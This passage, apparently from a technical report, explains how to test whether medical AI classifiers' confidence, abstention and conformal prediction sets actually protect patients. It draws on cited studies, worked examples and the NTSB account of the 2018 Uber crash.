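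Among models that weren't recalibrated after training, the best training method combined two penalties on confidence. Label smoothing replaces the target of 100% for the correct label with a slightly lower one, and entropy regularization lowers the training loss when the network spreads its probabilities across labels. Together they roughly halved the ECE on the two sets of unseen subtypes.

For single models, Roschewitz and colleagues also tested a small change to temperature scaling. They added pictures of textures, such as fabric and stone, to the data used to fit the temperature, with about one texture for every ten familiar images. This improved calibration under shift in every task, even though textures have nothing to do with mammograms. Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, so the textures cannot have taught the model to recognize unfamiliar images. They must have changed the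 temperature for all images, which would explain why the ECE on familiar images became noticeably worse on several tasks.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found a similar trade-off in large pretrained models for satellite images. Ordinary temperature scaling on clear images barely changed one model's ECE under heavy cloud, which went from 40.0 points to 40.3. Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the ECE on clear images, from about 3.6 points to 10.8.

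A maker who picks the version of its classifier with the lowest ECE on familiar images may therefore pick one that is more overconfident on unfamiliar images. The buyer should check that the evidence for premises 1 and 2 comes from the same version, with the same temperature.

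## Checking whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

A model can pass the tests for premises 1 and 2 and still fail to protect patients from its errors. Those tests mostly measure averages, such as the average confidence in a bin of familiar images or over a set of unfamiliar ones. But a safeguard uses the confidence on each image to decide whether to send it to a radiologist or let the model's answer stand. This protects patients only if wrong answers usually get lower confidence than right ones, so a tester needs to check that too.

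### Measuring the ranking

Failure-detection AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. If $R$ is the set of right answers, $W$ is the set of wrong ones and $c_i$ is the confidence of answer $i$, then

$$\text{AUROC}_f = \frac{1}{|R|\,|W|}\sum_{i \in R}\sum_{j \in W}\left(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\right).$$

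The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is 1 if every error has lower confidence than every right answer, 0.5 if confidence is unrelated to correctness, and 0 if every error has higher confidence than every right answer.

The risk-coverage curve describes what happens as a hospital raises the confidence threshold $\tau$. It plots the error rate among the answered cases, called the risk, against the coverage:

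$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{\text{answers with } c_i \ge \tau}{\text{all cases}}, \qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = \frac{\text{wrong answers with } c_i \ge \tau}{\text{answers with } c_i \ge \tau}$$

The area under this curve (AURC) is the error rate averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

Suppose two models each read ten X-rays, with confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.82, 0.75, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.52. Each model's average confidence is 0.80, and each gets eight answers right. Model A makes its two errors on its least confident answers, and model B makes its two on its most confident ones.

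| Cases answered | Errors by model A | Errors by model B |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 2 (20%) | 2 (20%) |
| The 8 most confident | 0 (0%) | 2 (25%) |
| The 4 with confidence above 0.9 | 0 (0%) | 2 (50%) |
| The 2 most confident | 0 (0%) | 2 (100%) |
| **Failure-detection AUROC** | 1 | 0 |
| **AURC** | 0.03 | 0.49 |

Sending answers with confidence below 0.9 to radiologists catches all of model A's errors and none of model B's. With model B, the hospital would pay radiologists to review six correct answers and then act on four others, two of which are wrong.

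A good reliability diagram would reveal the problem with model B. With the three bins used for the X-ray classifier, its ECE is 37 points, compared with 14 for model A. If a model is calibrated at every level of confidence, its accuracy must rise with its confidence, so its failure-detection AUROC can't be below 0.5. But calibration doesn't guarantee an AUROC above 0.5. Dietterich's constant classifier is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

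A badly calibrated model's confidence can also separate right answers from wrong ones well. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, simulated two models that gave the same answers to 10,000 cases. One model's confidence matched its true chance of being right, while the other's compressed the same chances into the range from 90% to 100%. Their ECEs were 0.02 and 0.45 respectively, but both had a failure-detection AUROC of 0.82 because their confidence scores ranked the cases in the same order.

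Whether a hospital needs calibration therefore depends on how it sets the threshold. A threshold calculated from costs, like the one Kompa and colleagues describe, requires calibrated confidences. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) points out that a hospital can instead choose the threshold that leaves an acceptable error rate on a validation set, which requires only a good ranking.

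The X-ray classifier has a failure-detection AUROC of 0.74 on its 1,000 familiar images if confidences in the same bin are treated as equal. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, 500 images go to radiologists, including 144 of the classifier's 179 errors. The classifier was right about the other 356 referred images, and the remaining 35 errors get through as silent failures.

AUROC can mislead a buyer comparing two models. For example, a model might make 100 errors and have an AUROC of 0.85. If retraining adds another 100 errors, all at the lowest confidence, its AUROC rises to about 0.93, although the model is no safer. Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC for such comparisons because it also counts the added errors.

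### Abstention in intensive care

*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) tested abstention on data from intensive-care patients. The models used health records, chest X-rays or both to detect 25 conditions, including pneumonia, shock and heart failure. MedFuse, which combines the two sources, had the best AUROC of the standard models and an average ECE of only about 2 points.

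The models then abstained on the most uncertain patients at a series of thresholds, and AUROC measured how well each model ranked ill patients above well ones among those who remained. Abstaining should have raised MedFuse's AUROC, but it averaged 0.705 across the thresholds, compared with 0.739 for all patients. The average was also lower than the all-patient score for the two other combined models and for models using only records or only X-rays.

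| Version of MedFuse | ECE (points) | AUROC, all patients | AUROC, averaged over thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.1 | 0.739 | 0.705 |
| With temperature scaling | 2.0 | 0.739 | 0.705 |
| Retrained with more weight on rare conditions | 4.9 | 0.742 | 0.764 |

Reweighting the rare conditions more than doubled the ECE but gave the best result under abstention. A buyer who chose the version with the lowest ECE would have chosen one of the two that got worse. But the improvement is uncertain, because the averages over thresholds have a reported spread of about 0.1, and Lechuga López and colleagues say the gains on individual conditions were rarely statistically significant.

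#### Why the two measures part

The AUROC in the last column measures how well the model separates ill patients from well ones. It differs from failure-detection AUROC, which measures how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. For a rare condition, one can rise while the other falls, even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

A calibrated model might give 800 of 1,000 patients a 2% risk of being ill, 100 a 20% risk and 100 a 60% risk. It is least confident about the patients at 60%, so it abstains on them first, although they include most of the ill patients. If the developers count each ill patient five times in training, the predicted odds are multiplied by about five, and the three risks become 9%, 56% and 88%. The model is then least confident about the middle group and abstains on that group first instead.

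| | Calibrated model | Reweighted model |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 points | 12 points |
| AUROC, all patients | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| True risk of the 100 patients referred | 60% | 20% |
| AUROC, remaining 900 patients | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Ill patients whom the model calls well | 36 | 16 |
| Well patients whom the model calls ill | 0 | 40 |
| Error rate, remaining 900 patients | 4.0% | 6.2% |

Abstention cuts the calibrated model's error rate from 7.6% to 4.0%, as intended, but its AUROC falls. This is because the model abstains on the high-risk patients, and the low-risk ones who remain are harder to tell apart. Reweighting keeps the high-risk patients among the confident answers, which raises the AUROC but ruins the calibration. The reweighted model misses fewer diagnoses but raises more false alarms, so a hospital could reasonably prefer either model, depending on which mistake does more harm.

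MedFuse's results for individual conditions fit this explanation. Under abstention, its AUROC rose for all nine conditions that affected more than 23% of the training patients and fell for 15 of the 16 rarer ones.

| Condition | Share of training patients | AUROC, all patients | AUROC, averaged over thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute cerebrovascular disease | 8% | 0.856 | 0.560 |
| Diabetes with complications | 12% | 0.855 | 0.676 |
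| Pneumonia | 19% | 0.750 | 0.669 |
| Heart failure | 31% | 0.792 | 0.842 |
| Disorders of lipid metabolism | 41% | 0.696 | 0.766 |

Lechuga López and colleagues go further, concluding that the models were uncertain when right and confident when wrong, particularly about rare conditions. Their main evidence is calibration error computed separately for patients with and without each condition. For MedFuse, it averaged 49 points for patients with the condition and 9 points for those without. But this calculation groups patients by an outcome the model could not have known. The perfectly calibrated model in the example would have errors of 58 points for ill patients and 6 points for well ones. Large errors on this measure are therefore normal for rare conditions and do not establish overconfidence.

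The study still gives a hospital good reason to worry about abstention. When a condition is rare, nearly all of a model's confident answers are "absent," so nearly all of its confident errors are missed diagnoses. The hospital can't tell from an overall ECE of 2 points how many of these there are.

### Abstention under severe shift

The intensive-care test used familiar patients. *Beyond Accuracy*, the study of satellite-image models, measured how much abstention helps as images get worse. It added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images for 16 networks and let each network abstain on the 10% of images it was least confident about. On clear images, abstaining raised accuracy on the rest. The gain shrank to zero as the damage became severe, and for a few networks abstaining slightly lowered accuracy.

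Part of this decline is arithmetic, because removing a tenth of the answers raises accuracy less when almost all of them are wrong. On clear images, where accuracy was 84%, a perfect ranking would remove ten errors from every 100 answers and raise accuracy to 93%. Under the heaviest cloud, where accuracy was 15%, removing the same number of errors would raise it only to 17%.

The ranking also got worse. The study reports the excess AURC, which is the AURC minus the lowest value possible at the same accuracy. A random ranking at accuracy $a$ has an expected excess of about $-a \ln a$, which allows a rough comparison between the levels of damage.

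| Images | Average accuracy | Most that abstaining on 10% could add | Measured excess AURC | Excess AURC of a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84% | 9.3 points | 0.038 | 0.15 |
| Moderate cloud | 34% | 3.8 points | 0.187 | 0.37 |
| Heaviest cloud | 15% | 1.7 points | 0.201 | 0.28 |

On clear images, ranking by confidence removed about three-quarters of the excess that a random ranking would have. It removed about half under moderate cloud and less than a third under the heaviest cloud. These fractions are approximate because they are calculated from averages over networks and data sets, but they show that confidence still ranked answers better than chance after it had stopped being useful as a safeguard.

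The networks also made many of the remaining errors with high confidence. For about 10% of the test images, the damage shifted the network's internal features unusually far, yet the network gave a wrong answer with more than 90% confidence. The share was 14% for networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 6% for those pretrained on ordinary photographs, so pretraining on the right kind of image did not help here.

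The image damage was synthetic, and a hospital would probably notice a scanner that reduced accuracy to 15%. Moderate damage is a more realistic danger, because the images may still look usable while radiologists get too few of the model's errors to review.

### Ensembles that agree on a wrong answer

Disagreement within an ensemble and distance from the training data are two alternatives to a single model's confidence. Both did badly in the wave-pattern experiment by Rocha and colleagues. Their networks learned the function $\sin(x^2 + y^2)$ from 1,200 points between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin, in one quarter of the plane. The networks then predicted its value at distances between 2.2 and 4.

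The function depends only on the squared distance from the origin and repeats each time the squared distance increases by $2\pi$, or about 6.28. At a distance of 3, the squared distance is 9, so the value is the same as at 9 − 6.28 = 2.72, which is inside the training range of 1 to 4.84. At a distance of 2.4, the squared distance is 5.76, and subtracting 6.28 gives a negative number, so no training point is a whole number of periods away. Someone who has found this rule can therefore work out the answer to the farther query from the training data, but not the answer to the nearer one.

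On queries whose answers the data determined, an ensemble of six networks had an error of 4.43, although the function's values stay between −1 and 1. The networks' predictions differed from each other by only about a quarter of that error, so a clinician who used this spread as a margin of error would have trusted the predictions far too much.

Distance and disagreement also marked the determined queries as the more uncertain ones, with AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.67 in the wrong direction.

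For a hospital, the reversed order is less worrying than the false confidence. Only a model that had found the exact rule could answer these queries, and the networks had not found it. Their error was slightly larger on these queries (4.43) than on the others (4.21), so flagging these queries as uncertain was reasonable for these networks.

In another test, on a function that falls with the square of distance, the ensemble's disagreement was only 9% of its error. Rocha and colleagues attribute this to the way ReLU networks extrapolate. All the members continue in nearly the same direction beyond the data, so their predictions are similar whether or not they are right. The experiments show that adding more networks of the same kind may not provide an independent check, but they used simple synthetic functions and cannot show how often this would happen with X-rays.

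### When confidence does rank errors usefully

If a model is calibrated on familiar inputs and its confidence varies from case to case, its more confident answers on those inputs must be right more often. The more its confidence varies, the better that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In benchmarks from 2022 and 2023, ranking answers by confidence was often useful, and elaborate alternatives rarely did better than ordinary softmax confidence.

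Bernhardt and colleagues tested nine confidence scores on familiar images from six medical data sets, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and photographs of the retina. Failure-detection AUROC was above 0.75 on every data set. No other score consistently beat softmax confidence, including scores from ensembles and from networks trained to predict errors. Ensembles usually made fewer errors than single models, but they were not consistently better at separating their remaining errors from correct answers. A threshold that wrongly referred 20% of the correct answers still missed many errors on most of the data sets.

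Jaeger and colleagues ran a broader comparison on photographs, house numbers and tissue slides, with several kinds of shift. Softmax confidence did best overall, and averaging it over repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off (Monte Carlo dropout) sometimes improved it. Methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs did better mainly on the images that are easiest to recognize as foreign, those from an entirely different task, such as house numbers shown to a network trained on animals and vehicles.

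The results for plain softmax confidence in convolutional networks show both the strength of the maker's reply and its limits.

| Data set | Shift | AUROC, familiar images | AUROC, shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations | 0.891 | 0.903 |
| CIFAR-10 | Corrupted images | 0.937 | 0.865 |
| Objects and animals | Unseen subtypes | 0.938 | 0.780 |
| Tissue slides | New hospital | 0.892 | 0.712 |

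Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well on all the familiar images. It did equally well at the new camera locations, so a shift does not always weaken the separation. But the separation weakened most at the new hospital, a kind of change that medical buyers should expect.

Storing confidence too coarsely can degrade a good ranking. A vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 was so confident that 32-bit arithmetic rounded many of its probabilities to exactly 1, which erased the differences between them. Its failure-detection AUROC was 0.95 with 64-bit numbers, 0.86 with 32-bit and 0.69 with 16-bit. A hospital system that displays or stores confidence as a whole percentage could also lose information, since 99.6% and 99.99% would both become 100%. The tester should therefore measure the ranking using the numbers that the hospital's software will use.

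Bungert and colleagues extended this kind of comparison to medical images under shift. On chest X-rays pooled from three large collections, softmax confidence had an AURC of 15.3% on familiar images, 18.6% on corrupted ones and 23.1% on images from a collection left out of training. Averaging over dropout runs did best overall, but lowered these figures by about a point or less. Bungert and colleagues found that none of the scores reliably prevented silent failures, and concluded that the systems available in 2023 were not generally reliable enough for clinical use.

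The best score also depended on the details of the shift. Dropout averaging made results worse on darkened chest X-rays and better on brightened ones. On skin images, one score beat all the others at a New York clinic but did poorly at a Barcelona clinic. A maker's result from one outside hospital is therefore weak evidence of performance at another. A buyer should ask for the failure-detection AUROC and the error rate at the planned threshold, both measured on the buyer's own images.

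## Working out what a neutral answer causes to happen

Premise 3 of the maker's argument is that a neutral answer leads to a safe action. A probability has no effect until software or a person acts on it by clearing a patient, ordering a scan or applying the brakes. Testing this premise requires tracing each neutral answer to the action that follows.

### The decision threshold

Suppose the hospital's software orders a CT scan for every patient whose probability of illness exceeds a threshold $t$, and clears everyone else. Let $p$ be a patient's true chance of being ill, $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm and $C_M$ the cost of a miss. Scanning the patient has an average cost of $(1-p)\,C_F$, and clearing the patient has an average cost of $p\,C_M$. Scanning is better when $p\,C_M > (1-p)\,C_F$, which rearranges to

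$$p > t = \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}.$$

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, express the same rule in odds, so that one acts when $p/(1-p)$ exceeds $C_F/C_M$. In their model, radiologists can differ in how they weigh the two mistakes.

*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives an example in which a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold for acting is a risk of 1/20, or 5%. In *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, missing a cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary invasive procedure, so the threshold is 20%. A 10% risk therefore justifies action in the first case but not in the second, and nobody can tell whether "10%" is a safe output without knowing how harmful each error is.

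### Two neutral answers with opposite effects

Suppose 2% of the training patients were ill. The hospital then receives 1,000 unfamiliar patients, 100 of whom are ill, and the classifier gives them all the same neutral answer. Suppose also that a radiologist would find 90% of the ill patients and wrongly flag 10% of the well ones. In the table, a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a miss as 19.

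| Output | What happens | Misses | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, the base rate | The software clears everyone | 100 | 0 | 1,900 |
| 50%, equal probabilities | The software orders 1,000 scans | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| "No answer" | A radiologist reads every image | 10 | 90 | 280, plus reading time |

Both numerical answers satisfy premise 2, but relying on the base-rate answer means missing every ill patient, and that answer would pass a confidence threshold of 0.9. Explicit deferral is the cheapest option unless reading an image costs more than 62% as much as an unnecessary scan.

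Answering 50% is not always safer than answering with the base rate. If only 30 of the 1,000 patients were ill, clearing everyone would produce a loss of 570, and scanning everyone a loss of 970. Scanning everyone is better only when more than 5% of the unfamiliar patients are ill, and the maker can't know that share in advance. Deferral would produce a loss of 154, plus reading time.

Equal probabilities can also fall below the threshold for action when there are many labels. A classifier that spreads its probability evenly over 26 skin conditions gives melanoma 3.8%. Software that refers patients at a 5% risk of melanoma would not refer any patient with this result.

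Clinical researchers usually make such comparisons with net benefit:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

*Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* counts a classifier as clinically valuable only if its net benefit exceeds that of both treating everyone and treating no one. For the 1,000 patients in the table, the net benefit is 0 for clearing everyone, 0.053 for scanning everyone and 0.085 for deferral. A buyer should ask for this comparison separately for unfamiliar patients.

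The safest approach for the hospital is to make "no answer" a separate software output that triggers its own action, much as Kang and colleagues made abstention one of their network's options. The software then needs a rule for when to abstain.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, a popular source of such rules, turns a model's probabilities into a set of plausible labels. A set with two labels can serve as a request for help. The common "split" version has four steps.

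1. Collect $n$ labelled cases that the developers did not use for training.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate $\alpha$. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, as the cutoff.
4. For a new case, keep every label whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

With 99 cases and $\alpha = 0.10$, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 30%. A triage system can then assign an action to each possible set.

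| Probability of "abnormal" | Labels kept | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Normal | Release without review |
| 50% | Normal and abnormal | Defer to a radiologist |
| 85% | Abnormal | Flag for urgent review |

With a cutoff of 0.4, a label would need a probability of at least 60% to be included, so the 50% answer would produce an empty set, which the system can also treat as a deferral. But at either cutoff, the system releases a patient who gets the 2% base-rate answer.

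If new patients come from the same population as the $n$ cases, the set contains the correct label at least $1-\alpha$ of the time. This share is the set's coverage, which differs from a selective predictor's coverage. Kompa and colleagues compare the guarantee to telling a cancer patient the average five-year survival rate instead of an estimate based on her own case. No method can give a useful guarantee for every patient without further assumptions. They add that the average guarantee does not generally hold under distribution shift, so a hospital with a new population has to collect new labelled cases.

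### A lung-cancer triage audit

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, examined what happens when a hospital does recalibrate. They applied models trained on one group of lung-cancer patients to another group with a lower death rate. The models predicted whether a patient would die within two years, as 28 of the 123 patients in the new group did (22.8%). The system released a patient if the prediction set contained only survival, flagged a patient if it contained only death, and otherwise deferred. Flags and deferrals both counted as human review.

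The coverage guarantee protects these 28 patients only weakly. Let $\pi$ be the share of patients who have the event and $C_{\text{ev}}$ the share of them whose set includes it. Even if the sets are right for every other patient, overall coverage is at most $\pi C_{\text{ev}} + (1-\pi)$. Since overall coverage must be at least $1-\alpha$,

$$C_{\text{ev}} \ge 1 - \frac{\alpha}{\pi}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.10$ and $\pi = 0.228$, the bound is 0.56, so the system could omit the event for 44% of the patients who have it and still meet its 90% guarantee. If the event affects 10% of patients or fewer, the bound is zero. In a population where 5% are ill, a system that released everyone would have 95% coverage.

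The audit randomly divided the new group into 31 patients for correcting the model's probabilities, 31 for setting the cutoffs and 61 for evaluation, and repeated this 200 times. The correction shifted every patient's log odds by the same amount so that the average predicted risk matched the observed death rate. The table gives the average results for a model based on clinical records.

| Rule | Patients sent for review | Share of event patients released |
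|---|---|---|
| One cutoff, uncorrected probabilities | 100% | 0% |
| One cutoff, corrected probabilities | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| Separate cutoffs for death and survival | 95.6% | 1.7% |

Correcting the average risk cut the reviewers' work by more than half and lowered overall coverage only slightly, from 91.7% to 91.0%. A hospital that looked only at workload and coverage would have approved the change. But out of every 1,000 such patients, the corrected system would release about 575 without review, including about 89 of the 228 who would die within two years. A random 575 would include about 131 of those 228, so the model's ranking helped, but not nearly enough for unattended use.

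A second model, based on features of the scans, released about 41% of the patients who died, with or without the correction, so the correction wasn't responsible in every case. A method that assumes pure label shift did even worse with that model, sending only 8% of patients for review and releasing 84.5% of those who died.

Separate cutoffs reduced these releases mainly by sending almost everyone to review. With $\alpha = 0.10$, step 3 needs at least nine deaths in the calibration group to produce a cutoff for "death". With fewer, the system keeps "death" in every set and can't release anyone. A calibration group of 31 patients contained only about seven deaths on average. In another test with 61 calibration patients, this shortage almost disappeared, but the system still sent 85% of patients to review and released 6.6% of those who died.

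The percentages are rough because every split reused the same 28 deaths. In 5% of the splits, the corrected single-cutoff rule released 77% or more of the event patients. Li, Liu and colleagues present the audit as evidence of a mechanism rather than as clinical validation, and a reviewer might not have been able to prevent the deaths. But a buyer can still ask how many of the patients who had the disease any triage system cleared without human review.

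### How clinicians respond to uncertainty

The calculation for the 1,000 patients assumed that a radiologist finds 90% of cases when the model defers. Developers usually take such a figure from people working without AI, but people may work differently when they know a model has deferred.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this with 259 US clinicians and the records of 45 patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician decided whether to treat patients for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which can occur together. They handled three cases alone and then six with AI. One group saw all the model's predictions. For the other group, the software withheld the wrong predictions and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. It also withheld a few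 correct ones, because no real system would select perfectly.

The table covers the decisions for which the software withheld a prediction or would have done so.

| Setting | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments omitted | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Model defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferring prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra omissions. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, although everyone in that group had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. The conditions the model reported may also have come to mind more easily. Omissions rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. That comparison was exploratory, and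 the two groups also differed in age and profession.

The unaided cases always came first, so fatigue could explain part of the rise. The study also used written cases in an online survey, where mistakes harmed nobody. Even so, the result makes it risky to assume that a deferred case gets the same care as an ordinary one. If deferral raised the radiologist's miss rate by 11 points in the earlier example, misses would rise from 10 to 21 and the total cost from 280 to 489. Deferral would still beat both numerical answers, but by less than in the maker's calculation.

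Displaying an uncertain probability also causes problems. Agarwal and colleagues had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without a model's probabilities. The model was more accurate than 78% of them, but seeing its probabilities did not improve their average performance. Radiologists did better with the probabilities when the model was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when its probability was in the middle of the range. Their estimates generally moved towards the model's, so a mid-range probability could make a good judgment worse.

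The radiologists gave the model's predictions too little weight overall. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to the model alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its output. This counts against Kompa and colleagues' suggestion to show the output with a warning when a model abstains, although the radiologists in the experiment got no warning.

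Smaller studies also suggest that people don't respond to displayed uncertainty cautiously enough for it to work as a safeguard. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians' average confidence in their own diagnoses was 7.82 when the system was confident and 7.69 when it was uncertain, a difference too small to suggest much extra caution. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, a study with four breast radiologists, participants reported changing their initial decision when the model was 70% to 80% certain and its heatmap looked plausible. A calibrated model is wrong on 20% to 30% of such answers, and a confidence threshold of 0.9 would have withheld all of them.

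In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed a model's outlines on scans. When the model's uncertainty was displayed, they rated their trust in the outlines at 3.8 out of 5 rather than 3.2, and finished each review in 38.6 seconds rather than 45.2. That is an improvement if the display directed them to the doubtful parts of the outline. If it only reassured them, they would be less likely to notice a mistake. The trust ratings and review times don't show which happened.

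Sets of labels may be easier to use than probabilities. In the three tasks of *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), people shown conformal sets were more accurate than people shown a fixed number of likely labels, though not always faster than people without sets. But *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that theory does not settle how best to act on a set. A radiologist given "normal or abnormal" learns that the model is unsure, but gets no probability to compare with the 5% threshold.

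### The cost of frequent abstention

If a model often abstains, clinics also need somewhere to send the patients. Google learned this in Thailand, where it gave clinics a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, a cause of blindness, in photographs of the eye. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven of these clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020). They found that the model required an image quality that the clinics could not always achieve.

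Google's medical AI rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses had taken many of the images in poor light while screening dozens of patients an hour. Patients whose images it rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or time off work. Nurses spent time retaking or editing rejected images, and were frustrated when they could see no sign of disease in them.

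Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, and aimed to screen 60% of those people each year. If a fifth of the people screened needed an extra visit, each specialist would see 2,700 more patients a year. The rule that Kompa and colleagues describe gives every abstention the same penalty, but in practice another referral does more harm as the queue grows.

A deferred patient who never reaches the specialist is no safer than one the model cleared. Suppose deferral in the 1,000-patient example required a second visit, and 30% of deferred patients didn't attend. Misses would rise from 10 to 37, and the total cost from 280 to 766.

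A more accurate model would not necessarily remove this problem. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a later study at nine Thai sites, in which the system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for specialists. Even so, 31.5% of the 7,651 patients needed a referral for eye disease, poor vision or an unreadable image. Specialists also checked every image as a precaution, so the study doesn't show how safe the system would be without them.

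Unusable images may be most common where specialists are scarcest. MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* describes a US study in which photographs from nine primary care sites were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics. A maker who measures a model's abstention rate at a specialist hospital could therefore badly underestimate how many patients a rural clinic would refer. Abstentions can also come all at once, for instance when a new scanner makes every image unfamiliar, so the hospital needs enough staff for that day as well as for an average one.

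### When there is no safe pause

A clinic can usually make a patient wait for a clearer answer, but a moving car keeps travelling while its software's output is uncertain. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), traces how the software's uncertain label for her affected the car's movements.

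The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. It then used the class to predict the object's goal. A vehicle in a lane, for example, would probably follow the lane. The software assigned no goal to an "other" object, so it predicted that the object would stay where it was, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the record of its earlier positions.

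| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
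| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

"Other" was an accurate label for an object that the software could not identify. The danger came when the software then treated the unknown object as stationary. A speed of zero is a plausible default, and plausible defaults can hide a failure, as Rocha and colleagues warned about average values. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the car planned to steer around a stationary object, but the woman kept walking, and 0.3 seconds later the plan no longer worked.

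Confident mistakes also contributed to the crash. The labels "vehicle" and "bicycle" were wrong, and the software never assigned pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. The crash is therefore weak evidence about how well the classifier's confidence was calibrated, but it shows that a tester who examined only the classifier would have missed the rules that made its uncertainty dangerous.

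By the time the software detected an emergency, it was too late to stop within the braking limits Uber had set. At 45 mph, those limits imply a stopping distance of about 42 metres, so braking had to begin about 2.1 seconds before impact. The software detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for another second, during which the car travelled almost 20 metres. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres.

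The human safeguard also failed. Uber relied on the operator to take over in an emergency, but the software did not alert her when the delay began, and the alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact. She had been looking down towards her phone and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and operator supervision among the contributing factors. It judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

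Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's history when the object's class changed, allowed for people crossing outside crosswalks, and braked without the delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time. The company reported no rise in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph. The simulation is also weak evidence of how the software would handle another unusual object, because the engineers had already studied that crash.

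Regulators use the term "minimal risk condition" for the safe state that an automated car should reach after a failure. Arizona's definition gives a complete stop as an example. But the Uber system reported no failure during the trip, so a rule that applies only after a failure would not have helped. Stopping for every uncertain label would also be dangerous, because a car that stops in a traffic lane may be hit from behind.

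A car can vary how strongly it responds to uncertainty. If hitting a person is 999 times as bad as slowing down unnecessarily, the car should slow when the probability of hitting a person exceeds 0.1%, which it could easily do for an unknown object near the road. When the software first assigned the label "other", the car was about 100 metres from the point of impact. Gentle braking from then on, at less than a third of Uber's limit, would have brought the car almost to a halt by the time it reached the pedestrian. The same policy would also slow the car for many harmless objects, and a developer has to measure the effect of this unnecessary slowing in traffic before choosing a threshold.

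## Testing language models that state their confidence or decline to answer

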